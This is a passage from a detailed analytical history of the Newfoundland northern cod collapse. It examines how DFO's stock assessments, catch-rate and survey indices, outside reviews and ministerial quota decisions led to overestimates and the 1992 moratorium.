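George Winters made much the same objection inside the department in November 1986. He headed the Newfoundland region's division for pelagic fish, shellfish and marine mammals, so he did not run the cod assessments. The June assessment had worried some scientists because inshore catches were poor while the official stock estimate was rising. In October, a meeting in St. John's sent CAFSAC a list of questions, and Winters wrote a working paper for the session that considered them. The paper stayed unpublished, but Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich quote it at length in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* Hutchings and Walters were prominent critics of the assessments,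 so they were not neutral witnesses, but the passages they quote are clear.

Winters complained that the assessors had two indices with widely divergent results and had assumed that the truth lay at an "intermediate (and arbitrary) point". He raised two possibilities they had not examined, that both indices might be wrong in the same direction or that only one might be biased. If only one was biased, he argued, the assessors should discard its result unless they could work out the size of the bias.

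He thought the bias came from how the scientists standardised the catch rates. They used a multiplicative model, which treats each catch rate as the product of separate effects for the vessel and gear, the month, the division and the year. It gives a single year effect for the whole stock, which is meaningful only if catch rates change in about the same proportion in every division. If they rise in one division and fall in another, the result depends on how much weight each division receives.

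The weight given to each area can determine whether the average catch rate rises or falls. Suppose that over several years trawlers' catch per hour falls from four tonnes to two in the north and rises from two to four in the south. An average that gives the north 80 percent of the weight falls from 3.6 to 2.4, while one that gives it 20 percent rises from 2.4 to 3.6. From 1984 the official calculation gave more weight to data with larger catches and more effort, so the places where the fleet did well counted for more. Winters weighted each division by the survey's estimate of the cod in it, and his index fell between 1983 and 1985, while the official one rose. He concluded that DFO had been overestimating the stock since 1977 and had recommended quotas that were too high.

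In its reply, CAFSAC acknowledged that the survey and the catch rates had diverged since 1983, and that a revised weighting brought the catch rates into line with the survey. It judged this level of uncertainty "not unusual" for cod stocks in the region and repeated the June estimate of growth since 1977. In answer to a separate question, however, it said that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock in every year since 1977. Catches that met the F0.1 target would have been 30 to 70 percent lower than those the scientists had advised. The department's own review committee had therefore accepted Winters's main conclusion about past quotas more than two years before the 1989 revision.

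Eleven years later, Murphy and Shelton answered Winters on three points. They argued that the poor inshore catches came from weak year-classes. They also objected that he took his index's weights from the survey, so scientists no longer had two independent measures. Third, later estimates, which are fairly secure for those years, show that the stock aged three and over grew by a factor of 1.6 between 1980 and 1985, while his index implied that it was shrinking.

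That last point counts against Winters's trend but not against his claim about the level of the stock. His suspicion about the divisions also had some support. When Baird and Bishop analysed the catch rates division by division in January 1989, they found a decline in 2J since 1983 and an overall rise in 3K and 3L. A single year effect for all divisions is misleading when their trends differ in this way. The assessors adopted a version of his remedy in 1987, weighting each division by its average survey biomass over the whole period instead of by its biomass in each year. The decline that Winters had found disappeared, and the two indices agreed closely.

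### The 1986 survey and the estimate of 1.5 million tonnes

CAFSAC had recommended several studies before the next assessment, in June 1987, including ones to test the assumptions of the multiplicative model, look for biases in the survey, and measure how many fish the crews discarded. The department did not carry out the most important of these in time. Hutchings and colleagues suggest that the autumn 1986 survey made the work seem less urgent, because it found far more cod than any earlier survey.

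The high reading nearly closed the gap between the survey and the catch rates, and that gap had been the main evidence that something was wrong. Baird and Bishop (1987), in *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO divisions 2J+3KL*, estimated that cod aged four and over weighed about 1.5 million tonnes in total in 1986, more than five times the 1976 total. They calculated that fishing at F0.1 would yield 293,000 tonnes in 1988. The quota for that year was 266,000 tonnes, and Baird and colleagues in one place give this lower figure as the projected catch.

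Fish born from 1980 to 1982, which were four to six years old in 1986, made up about 80 percent of the 1.5 million tonnes. Trawlers and inshore gear had caught few of them by then, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the two indices.

Baird and colleagues later explained why they had trusted the 1986 survey. They knew the stock could not have grown so fast in a year, but they had reasons to think the 1984 and 1985 estimates were too low. Water near the seabed had been colder in those two years than in any other since the surveys began, which could have kept cod away from the net. The survey had also found fewer flatfish of some species that were barely fished, which suggested that it had missed fish. The 1984 survey had started early, in August instead of October.

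These doubts were justified. When the scientists reanalysed the data, they found that the 1984 and 1985 surveys were indeed low, but that the 1986 survey was also too high, and its error mattered more. Once a year-class is old enough for the survey net to catch it fully, at about age five, its numbers can only fall unless fish move in from elsewhere. The survey normally showed this steady decline from one year to the next, but in 1986 many year-classes seemed to grow. The likeliest explanation is that the survey caught a larger share of the fish that were there.

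The scientists could have used the commercial catch-rate index as a check, but did not. It had risen fairly steadily since 1978 and dipped slightly in 1986, and they dismissed the dip as no larger than one in 1982. For the 1987 assessment, at least, the survey did more harm than the catch rates. Murphy and Shelton point out that the catch rate was the more accurate index, since it showed little change between 1985 and 1986, as do later estimates of the stock.

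### The revision of January 1989

The scientists reassessed the stock in autumn 1988 with a new program, ADAPT, short for adaptive framework. It tries out different numbers of surviving fish, works out the index values that each would produce, and keeps the numbers that minimise

sum of (ln observed index − ln predicted index)²

over all the ages and years in the data. This replaced the choice among competing tests with one stated rule. The scientists saw at once that they had been overestimating the stock. They waited a few months for the 1988 survey and catch data, then repeated the exercise in January 1989.

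Baird and Bishop ran ADAPT twice for that assessment, once with each index. The survey run had 77 observations, covering seven ages in each of eleven years, while the catch-rate run had only one for each year. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the fishing mortalities, assuming natural mortality of 0.2, and apply to cod old enough to be fully exposed to the fishery.

| | Survey | Catch rates | Average adopted |
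|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing mortality in 1988 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.436 |
| Share of fish that escape fishing in a year | 57% | 74% | 65% |
| Stock implied by a catch of 100 tonnes | 252 tonnes | 424 tonnes | 310 tonnes |

The two runs also showed opposite trends in the stock. In the survey run, the number of cod aged three and over had been falling since 1985 and was at its lowest since 1980, while in the catch-rate run it had risen fairly regularly since 1978. Baird and Bishop averaged the two fishing mortalities and estimated that the stock had peaked at 1.2 million tonnes in 1984 and had since declined to about a million. Fishing mortality had been about 0.45 since 1982, more than twice the target. At F0.1 the catch for 1989 would be 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's quota of 266,000.

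Even this cut was probably too small. The averaged mortality implies a stock about a quarter larger than the survey run does, so a calculation from the survey alone would have given a catch nearer 100,000 tonnes. In the joint calibration of autumn 1988, the survey had about seven times the weight of the catch rates because it supplied a separate figure for each age. Running the two indices separately and averaging the results gave them equal weight, although the catch-rate run fit less well. Baird and Bishop saw patterns in that run's errors that pointed to a badly specified model, but they did not try a more complex one because eleven data points were too few.

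Their judgement about young fish also turned out to be optimistic. They calculated that the 1984 year-class had 214 million three-year-olds, but raised the figure to 255 million for the forecast because historical experience made such a weak class unlikely for a stock of that size. They lowered their figure for the 1985 class by about a tenth. By 1991, Baird and colleagues ranked the 1984 class among the weakest in a record of 28 years.

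The January assessment also shows that the 1986 survey had lost influence. When Baird and Bishop left it out, the estimate of fishing mortality rose by only 14 percent. In 1987 the survey had been the newest of nine yearly readings and the main guide to the current size of the stock, but two years later newer readings had replaced it in that role. The following year's assessment confirmed the size of the correction, putting the 1986 stock at about 60 percent of the figure published in 1987.

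### The last assessments before the moratorium

In 1990 and 1991 the scientists used both indices in one calibration and entered the catch rates by age. They left out the years 1978 to 1982 because they thought Canadian crews were still learning to fish the offshore grounds then, and that their improvement had inflated the index.

The 1990 assessors also compared the logbook catch rates with those that government observers had recorded at sea. The observer data covered 29,864 tows between 1980 and 1989, and the two sets gave very similar results. This is evidence that the companies were not distorting their records enough to matter. The comparison could not reveal that the fleet was concentrating on the remaining dense schools, because the observers travelled on the same ships.

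From 1989 the trawlers' index stayed high while the stock fell. A second error then appeared in the survey, which had found large numbers of young cod born in 1986 and 1987. Scientists expected these fish to support the fishery in the early 1990s, but they disappeared from the survey between 1991 and 1993, at ages five and six. In later calculations, the early survey readings for these two year-classes are far higher than the model can fit. Murphy and Shelton attribute most of the downward revisions after 1991 to them.

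The scientists still used the catch rates in January 1992 but had dropped them by May, and the final assessments before the July moratorium relied on the survey alone. By then the survey index had begun to fall steeply.

### The case against the catch rates

Hutchings and his colleague Ransom Myers made the best-known criticism of these assessments in *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?* (1994). According to Murphy and Shelton, Hutchings and Myers named reliance on commercial catch rates as one of two prime causes of overfishing between 1977 and 1991. Estimates based on catch rates showed the stock tripling from 1978 to 1988, while estimates based on surveys showed little change. Hutchings and Myers attributed the difference to Canadian trawlers becoming better at finding and catching cod.

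Hutchings and Myers also argued that the assessors were wrong to assume in their calibration that the catch rate was proportional to the stock. They fitted a power curve instead and found that the catch rate varied with about the 0.4 to 0.5 power of stock size, which is close to the square-root case worked through earlier.

Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire (1996) took up the argument in a paper on the lessons of the collapse for stock assessment. Murphy and Shelton complain that the paper added no new analysis and rested its criticism almost entirely on Hutchings and Myers's exponent. Hutchings and colleagues also cite Walters and Maguire for the wider point that the most recent estimates in these reconstructions are often badly wrong. DFO's staff had reached the same view of their own work. Murphy and Shelton call this the "ever-present" retrospective problem, in which scientists keep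 revising past estimates of the stock as new data come in, usually downwards for northern cod.

Hutchings and Myers went further, suggesting that the overestimates probably reflected management's expectation in the late 1970s that the stock would grow quickly. Murphy and Shelton read this as a veiled accusation that DFO's scientists had distorted the data to suit policy, and rejected it. The assessments do include some optimistic choices, such as the forecast for the 1984 year-class. But the scientists also cut their own estimates in 1984, 1985, 1988 and 1989, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to meet a political target.

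### The reply from the assessors' side

Murphy and Shelton mainly argue that Hutchings and Myers did not test the index that the assessors had used. For the years 1984 to 1991, Hutchings and Myers compared raw catch rates from one size class of Canadian trawler with the total weight of the stock. The assessors of the early 1990s used standardised rates, split them by age and compared them with numbers of fish. The assessors also minimised squared differences between logarithms, so an error of 20 percent counted about the same whether the catch rate was high or low. For the longer series, Murphy and Shelton argue that the power curve appeared only because Hutchings and Myers fitted one curve to two fleets whose data followed separate lines.

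They then re-estimated the stock using only the survey for calibration, so that the catch rates could not influence the answer, and fitted both a straight line and a power curve to the assessors' index at each age. The two fits differed only slightly, and only at ages five and six. A straight line through the origin described the data well until about 1988. The points for 1989 and 1990 lay above it, so trawlers were catching more than the size of the stock would predict.

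In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) compared several forms of the relationship between catch rates and stock size, and re-estimated the stock's history from survey data alone. He found that calibrating with catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but saw no evidence that the assumed form of the relationship was a significant factor in the collapse.

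The stock's growth before 1985 gives some support to this side. Baird and colleagues report that the commercial catch-rate index more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, while by the later official estimate the stock roughly doubled, from about half a million tonnes to just over a million. If the catch rate followed the square root of the stock, the stock must have grown about ninefold. No curve with an exponent below one fits the official estimate, because such a curve makes the catch rate change proportionally less than the stock, whether the stock is growing or shrinking.

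The same figures are a problem for Murphy and Shelton, however. If the index was proportional to the stock in those years, it should have only doubled as well. The comparison is rough, because trawlers mostly catch older cod, whose weight may have grown faster than the total. But the extra rise fits Baird and colleagues' own conclusion that the index rose partly because the fleet was becoming more efficient. Murphy and Shelton reject that explanation because the points for 1978 to 1984 lie close to a straight line when they plot the index against the weight of cod aged four and over.

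One of their answers to Hutchings and Myers also fails. They attribute the larger rise in the catch rates to the trawlers' index having 2.2 times the survey's catchability. But a constant catchability affects only the level of an index, not its percentage changes. Two indices proportional to the same stock would rise by the same factor, so the catchability of at least one must have changed. Since the stock about doubled by 1985, most likely the catch rates exaggerated the growth and the survey, with its low readings in 1984 and 1985, understated it.

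Murphy and Shelton's test of the power curve is also weaker than it looks, because it covers the eight years from 1983 to 1990, when the stock had not yet fallen far enough to show a curve clearly. A hyperstable catch rate would first show up as a few points above the line at the end of the series, which is what they found for 1989 and 1990. They allow that cod packing into a small area could explain those points. Two years later, Rose and Kulka found a negative correlation for the whole stock, which fits neither a straight line through the origin nor a curve with a positive exponent.

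### What both sides accept

Critics and assessors agree that DFO overestimated the stock for most of the period from 1977 to 1988, that fishing mortality ran at about twice the intended rate, and that catch rates contributed to the overestimates. Murphy and Shelton accept that catch rates had this effect in the early 1980s, when the joined series inflated the estimates, and in the last years before the moratorium, when trawlers kept up their catches by fishing a few dense schools. Both sides also accept that the 1986 survey estimate was far too high and shaped the 1987 assessment. Hutchings and colleagues blame the scientists for including it without enough suspicion.

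These shared points show that DFO did not simply trust the trawlers and ignore its own surveys. Most assessments from 1984 used the survey, and the worst single overestimate of the later 1980s came when the survey agreed with the catch rates. The shared points also rule out a full defence of the catch rates. In January 1989, by the assessors' own figures, the run based on catch rates implied a stock of fully fished cod about 70 percent larger than the run based on the survey did, and the advice used a fishing mortality halfway between the two.

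The remaining disagreement, over the shape of the relationship between catch rates and stock size, matters because it affects what the scientists could have done. If Hutchings and Myers were right, the curve was already in the data, and a different equation would have corrected the estimates while there was still time. If catchability instead jumped after 1988, no equation fitted to the earlier years would have predicted it. The scientists could have detected the jump only by comparing the catch rates with another measure of the stock, but their survey readings were few and noisy, and the reading for one crucial year was wrong.

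## Inshore catches, outside reviews and the quotas that were set

By 1985, inshore fishers were questioning the official view of the stock. DFO's scientists included inshore landings in the cohort analysis but never used inshore catch rates to calibrate it. Fishers with traps and gillnets could influence the estimate only by complaining, which they did through their association and at public hearings.

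### Inshore and offshore catches after 1982

*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, lists the catches from 2J3KL alongside the quotas. The figures are in thousands of tonnes, and those from 1989 on are provisional.

| Year | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Quota (TAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 |
| 1983 | 106 | 126 | 260 |
| 1984 | 98 | 135 | 266 |
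| 1985 | 80 | 151 | 266 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 266 |
| 1987 | 79 | 156 | 256 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 266 |
| 1989 | 103 | 151 | 235 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 190 |

Between 1982 and 1985 the inshore catch fell by 29 percent and the offshore catch rose by 29 percent, so the total stayed at about 230,000 tonnes. Inshore fishers blamed the trawlers, which caught cod in winter before the fish could migrate to the coast.

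Murphy and Shelton attribute the fall in inshore catches to weak year-classes instead. They combined several measures of year-class strength and found that many cod were born in 1973 and 1974, few in 1976 and 1977, and many again from 1980 to 1983. Each group reached the inshore gear some years later. In 2J the gillnet catch was at its peak from 1979, fell from 1983 to 1985 and rose again from 1986, as their explanation predicts. Weak year-classes probably explain most of the fall, but trawlers also increased their catch from the same stock in those years.

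Inshore landings were a poor guide to the stock. According to later official estimates, the stock grew until 1985 and then declined, while the inshore catch fell until 1986 and then rose to 113,000 tonnes in 1990. The trap catch in 1988 was the largest since at least 1975, according to Baird and Bishop, yet that was the year DFO's scientists realised that they had been overestimating the stock.

Catch rates might have been a better measure, but nobody had recorded the fishing effort of most inshore boats. DFO's scientists instead used purchase slips, the forms that fish plants filled in when they bought a catch. They treated each slip as about one day's fishing and calculated the catch per slip. In the 1988 assessment, this figure peaked in 1982 and then declined. It had been falling in 2J since 1983 and in 3K since 1982, but was fairly stable in 3L.

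The scientists then stopped using the slips, probably because from 1986 plants could divide one landing among several slips, which lowers the catch per slip even when the fishing is just as good. This change cannot explain declines that began three or four years earlier, though the weak year-classes might. The department therefore had a falling inshore index, but could not tell whether the later part of the decline was caused by fewer fish or by the change in how plants used the slips.

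### The Keats review and the Alverson task group

In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association, which represented small-boat fishers, commissioned three biologists at Memorial University to review DFO's assessments. Their review, usually called the Keats report, was the first independent one, according to *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, a Memorial master's report that draws heavily on the sociologist Chris Finlayson's study of DFO. The biologists criticised the department's data and statistics and concluded that since 1977 the fleets had caught between 30 and 50 percent of the harvestable stock each year, against a target of about 20 percent. DFO dismissed the report as "superficial".

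The department's own later figures support the Keats range. The share of the fishable stock that boats catch in a year is

share caught = F ÷ (F + M) × (1 − e^−(F+M))

If natural mortality, *M*, is the usual 0.2, the target fishing mortality, *F*, of 0.2 means catching 16 percent of the stock each year, a little under the figure DFO usually quoted. DFO's January 1989 estimate of *F*, about 0.45, means catching 33 percent, and its estimate from the survey alone, 0.57, means catching 40 percent. The Keats group had therefore reached roughly the right answer more than two years before DFO did.

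Criticism continued, and in 1987 the federal fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, appointed the Task Group on Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries, chaired by D. L. Alverson, a fisheries scientist from Seattle. Murphy and Shelton quote its mandate, which was to analyse the causes of the 1982 to 1987 declines in certain inshore fisheries. The master's report says the task group broadly agreed with Keats. By this account, DFO had read doubtful data too optimistically for years, and so had underestimated fishing mortality and overestimated the growth of the stock.

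Emery's paper records that the stock estimate of January 1989 was about two-thirds of what both DFO's review committee and the task group had estimated in 1987. If so, Alverson's group criticised DFO's record on fishing mortality but still estimated the current stock to be about as large as the department did. The autumn 1986 survey, which had inflated DFO's own estimate, may have misled the task group too, and an independent review is a weaker check when it has to rely on the same faulty data.

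### What inshore fishers reported later

After the collapse, researchers asked fishers about unrecorded catch rates. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000) reports that, according to fishers, catch rates fell by 40 percent in the trap fishery and 75 percent in the gillnet fishery between 1980 and 1991.

Fishers also described working harder to make up for this. They set larger traps, changed the trap design so that fewer fish escaped, used smaller meshes, and left their nets in the water longer. If the catch per trap falls by 40 percent and the number of traps doubles, the total catch rises by 20 percent. A gillnet fisher whose catch per net falls to a quarter of its old level needs four times as many nets to land the same weight.

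Hutchings and Ferguson also estimated that unreported inshore catches may have tripled between the early 1980s and the end of the decade. Nets left longer in the water spoil more of the fish, and smaller meshes catch more cod that are too small to sell. Cohort analysis would miss these deaths and make fishing mortality seem lower than it was. They concluded that the stock had declined gradually, and suggested that falling catch rates, rising effort and growing unreported catch may be general signs that a stock is about to collapse.

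Fishers gave these figures after their fishery had closed, and in hindsight they may have remembered a steeper decline than occurred. The written records support them only in part. Hutchings and Myers used purchase-slip data for 1985 to 1991 and reported that catch rates had fallen in the trap fisheries of 3K and 3L and in the gillnet fisheries of several bays. Murphy and Shelton rechecked the work and found that the data included nets set for herring, capelin and flatfish. They also found that Hutchings and Myers had missed an implied decimal point in the effort column, which made their catch rates ten times too low, and that the records covered only boats longer than 35 feet (about 11 metres), which landed a small part of the inshore catch.

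After correcting what they could, Murphy and Shelton still found falling gillnet catch rates in all three of the areas they examined in 3L. They found a decline in 3L trap catch rates when they averaged the individual rates, but not when they divided the combined catch by the combined days. They found no clear decline in 3K with either method. To see how the two methods can differ, suppose one boat catches 4 tonnes in one day and another catches 20 tonnes in ten days. The average of their daily rates is 3 tonnes, while their combined catch divided by their combined days is about 2.2. If the next year the first boat catches 2 tonnes in one day and the second catches 22 tonnes in ten, the average of the rates falls 30 percent to 2.1, but the combined figure does not change.

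Trap catches boomed in much of the region until just before the moratorium. In Trinity Bay this was partly because fishing effort rose, by four to six times between 1987 and 1990 according to Murphy and Shelton. Cod born in 1986 and 1987 were also entering the traps. Gillnet catches, however, were poor everywhere in 1991. Traps catch many immature cod and gillnets catch older ones, so these catches are consistent with a stock that had plenty of young fish and a declining number of old ones. Scientists could have learned more by tracking each gear separately than from the total inshore catch.

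### The stock's range as an early signal

In the research surveys, Atkinson and colleagues (1997) found that the area holding 90 percent of the stock began to shrink in 1989, two years before their biomass figures fell.

If a survey net catches twice its usual share of the fish at every station, the biomass estimate doubles, but the area holding 90 percent of the fish stays the same because it depends only on how spread out the fish are. A survey error like that of 1986 would have had little effect on an index of range if it affected all stations about equally.

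The shrinking of the cod's range was not obvious at the time. In the autumn 1988 survey, shortly before the cod disappeared from the north, Baird and Bishop found 54 percent of the biomass in 2J, the northernmost division, compared with an average of 41 percent from 1981 to 1987. Managers also could not have worked out from this signal how many fish were left or what quota to set. The shrinking range would have been most useful in 1990 and 1991, as a reason to doubt forecasts that the stock would soon grow.

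### The quota for 1989

Until the end of 1988, ministers set quotas close to or below the level their scientists calculated. But on 8 February 1989, Siddon set a provisional quota of 235,000 tonnes, although the January assessment implied 125,000. The aim, as quoted by Emery, was to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size".

If a catch of 125,000 tonnes corresponded to an *F* of 0.2, the formula above gives an *F* of a little over 0.4 for 235,000 tonnes. That is double DFO's target and nearly the rate it had just estimated for 1988. Although the minister cut the quota by 12 percent, the boats would still remove about as large a fraction of the stock as before.

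The minister faced an industry that had expanded in expectation of much larger catches. In 1982 a federal task force under Michael Kirby had projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. The minister also had no control over the European fleets that fished the part of the Grand Bank outside the 200-mile limit, even though NAFO had declared a moratorium there. Their catches pushed the 1989 total above the quota, to 253,000 tonnes.

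### The Harris panel

Four days after setting the quota, the government appointed the seven-member panel under Leslie Harris. Its members included Alverson; John Pope, a scientist at the British government's fisheries laboratory; and Maxfield Short, who directed the inshore sector of the fishers' union. Panel members used the British laboratory's computers to test DFO's calculations with other models, which gave fishing mortalities in the same range as DFO's.

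The panel held hearings in thirteen towns from Labrador to Halifax and heard about seventy-eight presentations. Most came from inshore fishers, who said their landings kept falling although they were spending more on boats and gear. They blamed trawlers on the spawning grounds, foreign fleets, seals, and gillnets that bigger boats set across the cod's route to shore. The panel reported that a common refrain was "We told them so, but they wouldn't listen." Speakers for the offshore trawling communities argued that their communities were the ones in danger.

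Harris's panel reported in February 1990 that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the intended rate. The stock had still grown until 1984, mostly because many young fish had joined it. The panel thought that "false data signals" and overconfidence had misled the scientists, who had not recognised the risk of basing advice on short, unreliable data series. It also suggested that if the scientists had been less committed to the idea that the strategy was working, they might have treated the inshore fishers' growing scepticism as a warning and looked harder at the assessment's known weaknesses.

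The panel's most urgent recommendation was to reduce fishing mortality (*F*) from 0.45 or more to 0.30 or below at once, and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. It warned that even with *F* below 0.30, the stock would probably recover so slowly that ordinary changes in the environment could reverse the recovery. It also asked the Department of Fisheries and Oceans to build a catch-rate index for the inshore fishery, make more survey tows, and let outside scientists review its assessments.

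But the panel, the sharpest official critic of the assessments, had full access to the data and saw no immediate threat to the survival of the stock. It expected a serious decline if catches stayed where they were, but did not foresee a collapse within two years.

### From the panel's report to the moratorium

On 30 March 1990 the fisheries minister, by then Bernard Valcourt, released the report and accepted its basic principles, but he rejected any further cut in that year's quota because of the hardship it would cause. The government pointed out that it had already cut the quota by 25 percent since 1988, to 199,262 tonnes. By the January 1989 figures, an *F* of 0.30 would have allowed a catch of about 180,000 tonnes, and the stock had shrunk since then. The fleets caught 219,000 tonnes. In May the government announced a five-year, $584 million programme to rebuild stocks, help workers who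 lost their jobs and diversify the economy.

Forecasts for the stock had also become more hopeful by this time. *Northern Cod*, a report from the American ocean ecosystem research programme U.S. GLOBEC, put the stock's decline at around 10 percent in 1989 and 1990. The 1983 and 1984 year-classes were weak, with about 150 million fish each at age three against an average of around 300 million. The 1986 and 1987 year-classes looked much stronger than average, and the report anticipated further growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes. The 1991 quota of 190,000 tonnes was reasonable on that forecast, but the young fish of 1986 and 1987 vanished from the survey between 1991 and 1993.

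The 1991 catch fell far short of the quota. The provisional total was 150,000 tonnes, although Canadian surveillance suggested that foreign boats had taken about 20,000 tonnes more than they reported. Inshore boats caught about half their allowance. The first quotas of the 1970s had already shown that a quota does not protect the stock if the fleets cannot fill it. Even so, in December the government set the 1992 quota at 185,000 tonnes.

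On 24 February 1992 Canada cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes, which ended the winter trawl fishery. The traditional inshore fishery could continue without catch limits. In June, NAFO's Scientific Council met at Canada's request to check the Canadian assessment, and estimated that fishing at the standard rate would yield 50,000 tonnes for the year. Canada imposed the moratorium on 2 July.

Up to 1988, the main mistake was in measurement, because ministers were following estimates that were too high. In 1989 and early 1990, the mistake was in their decisions, since they knew that fishing mortality was about twice the target and chose to reduce it slowly. Both problems occurred in 1991, because an overoptimistic forecast made a high quota look safe.

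The delay led to much larger catches. If the fleets had caught 125,000 tonnes in each of 1989 and 1990, they would have left about 222,000 tonnes more cod in the water, before allowing for growth and natural deaths. That is between a third and two-fifths of DFO's July 1992 estimate of the total weight of cod aged three and over. Ministers alone could not have prevented all of the excess, because foreign fleets caught some of it outside the 200-mile limit.

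### The charge of information control

In the 1997 paper that quoted Winters's critique, Hutchings and colleagues argued that DFO's structure had let politics and bureaucracy interfere with its science. They wrote that the department, because it both did the research and managed the fishery, had "intentionally or unintentionally" permitted scientific uncertainty to be suppressed. They also faulted it for failing to document legitimate disagreements among its scientists. They drew their examples from cod and Pacific salmon habitat, and called for a debate about moving fisheries science to a politically independent organisation.

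DFO's leaders responded angrily to the article. The Canadian Association of University Teachers took the authors' side, and its report *Battle over fisheries policy* describes a letter from the deputy minister, William Rowat, to the head of the council that published the journal. In it, he accused the authors and publishers of "tabloid journalism". On 24 June the department faxed the news media a statement saying that the authors had distorted incidents from the 1980s and that their article was "science fiction". Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, quotes this statement and says that it added little to the discussion of independence. DFO also invited the authors to a public debate in St. John's.

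According to CAUT, officials told DFO's scientists not to discuss the matter with the media. Ransom Myers, who had recently left the department, told the *Ottawa Citizen* that DFO suppressed papers whose conclusions it disliked. Two senior officials sued him over his comments. Thirty-six scientists signed a letter defending the critics.

An internal DFO document from 1993 supports part of the charge. In it, the department's scientists in Newfoundland complained that management was fostering "scientific deception, misinformation and obfuscation". Hutchings also describes how the 1992 press release came to include a graph projecting that the spawning stock would grow about tenfold by 1994. Scott Campbell, who ran DFO's northern cod research programme, told him that nobody had reviewed the projection. When DFO scientists criticised it at a meeting in Ottawa, they learned that it was too late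 to change because the minister already had the graph. Three years later, a director general at first barred a DFO scientist from presenting joint work that found little evidence that seals were to blame for the collapse. He then allowed a talk but no printed copies.

These incidents date from 1992 or later, so they are relevant to how the department explained the collapse but could not have affected the quotas set before it. Hutchings is also a party to the dispute, and acknowledges that most interference left no written record. William Schrank, an economist at Memorial University who had long studied the fishery, cautioned in 1997 that blaming the government was popular but that the science had also been wrong. He pointed to Alverson's findings and noted that DFO itself had turned to outside inquiries.

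Secrecy does not explain the 1989 quota either, because the advice to halve the catch alarmed people throughout the industry, and the minister openly chose a higher figure and gave his reasons. The charge of secrecy is strongest for 1986, when Winters's working paper stayed inside the department. With access to that paper, the inshore fishers' association could have answered DFO's dismissal of the Keats review with calculations by one of DFO's own scientists.

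## Overfishing, cold water and the threshold that was crossed

Scientists broadly agree that fleets were catching a large share of the northern cod by 1990. They disagree about whether fishing alone caused the stock to collapse, or whether cold water, scarce food and a change in the cod's movements also contributed. The answer would help show what kind of threshold the stock crossed and whether better measurements could have revealed it in advance.

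### Fishing as the only important cause

In his 1996 review of the research, Hutchings named excessive fishing mortality as the "sole significant cause" of the collapse. Much of the statistical support comes from two papers he wrote with Ransom Myers and Nicholas Barrowman.

Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1996), in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, compared 20 cod stocks. If poor conditions for young fish had caused the declines, few juveniles should have survived in the year-classes that would have made up the spawning stock at its lowest point. They found that juvenile survival in those year-classes was not low, but that fishing mortality was very high in the years before the collapses and kept rising as the stocks shrank.

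In the second paper, *Why do fish stocks collapse*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) examined recruitment, the number of young fish that join a stock each year, in six Canadian cod stocks whose fisheries had closed by 1993. They detected no difference between recruitment in the year-classes that mattered most for the collapse and recruitment in earlier years. They calculated that their test would almost certainly have detected an overall fall of 20 percent. A fall in one stock alone would have been harder to detect.

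Their result depends on which record of young fish is right. Cohort analysis, which adds up the recorded catches, showed recruitment falling from the early 1980s, but the research surveys did not. Myers and his co-authors suspected that crews were throwing small cod overboard. If a year-class has 300 million three-year-olds and crews discard 100 million of them dead, the analyst doesn't count those fish and concludes that the class was weak. To test this, the researchers compared death rates at different ages. In all six stocks, young cod died at a high rate when fishing mortality among adults was high, as they would if crews discarded more fish when they fished harder.

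Deaths from natural causes could produce a similar pattern, because cohort analysis normally assumes that they occur at a fixed rate. Suppose a year starts with 100 fish, boats catch 30, 40 die of cold or hunger, and 30 survive. An analyst who assumes the usual natural mortality of 0.2 would work back to about 70 fish at the start and conclude that boats had caught 43 percent of them, when they had caught 30 percent. If cold or hunger killed young and old cod together, the calculated mortality would rise at all ages at once, even with no extra discarding.

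The surveys are also hard to rely on, because most of the young cod they showed from 1986 and 1987 later vanished. Either those fish died without anyone recording it, or there were never that many.

After examining eight cod stocks in *Recent Declines in Cod Species Stocks in the Northwest Atlantic* (1996), DFO scientist Alan Sinclair concluded instead that weak year-classes and slower growth had started most of the region's declines. He took his recruitment figures from cohort analysis, so the objection about discards applies to them. In five of the stocks, the large rise in fishing mortality came only after the spawning stock had begun to shrink. Northern cod was an exception. Its fishing mortality stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 after 1977, then rose sharply in the late 1980s, apparently before the spawning stock fell.

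### Whether the cod moved south

Rose and colleagues also blame overfishing, but they argue that a southward shift in the late 1980s and early 1990s made the cod much easier to catch. Hutchings and Myers had rejected this idea in their 1994 paper, arguing that the fleets fished out local groups of cod in the north first and then moved south. A map of the surviving fish would then appear to show a migration even if no cod had moved.

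The best evidence that the cod really shifted south comes from a change over a few months. In autumn 1990, the research survey still found cod fairly abundant in the north. When the winter fishery began, trawlers found hardly any there, but catch rates in the south were very high. The fleet could not have caught the northern fish in between. The catch per tow in DFO's autumn survey also rose five- to sixfold within the Bonavista corridor in 1990, while the stock as a whole was shrinking.

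The survey found cod in the north in the autumns of 1990 and 1991, which Hutchings took as evidence against a shift. Rose and his co-authors replied that cod spread out to feed in summer, so an autumn survey could find them in places where they no longer spent the winter or spawned.

They also argued that if local fishing had caused the losses, cod should have disappeared first in 3L, the southern division, where trawlers made more tows. From the 1980s until the moratorium, trawlers made an average of 4,034 observed winter and spring tows a year in 3L and 2,452 in 2J, the northern division. But catch rates were higher in the north for most of the decade, which weakens this argument. At the catch rates observed in 1987, and with tows of equal length, 2,452 tows in the north would remove about one and a half times as much cod as 4,034 tows in the south.

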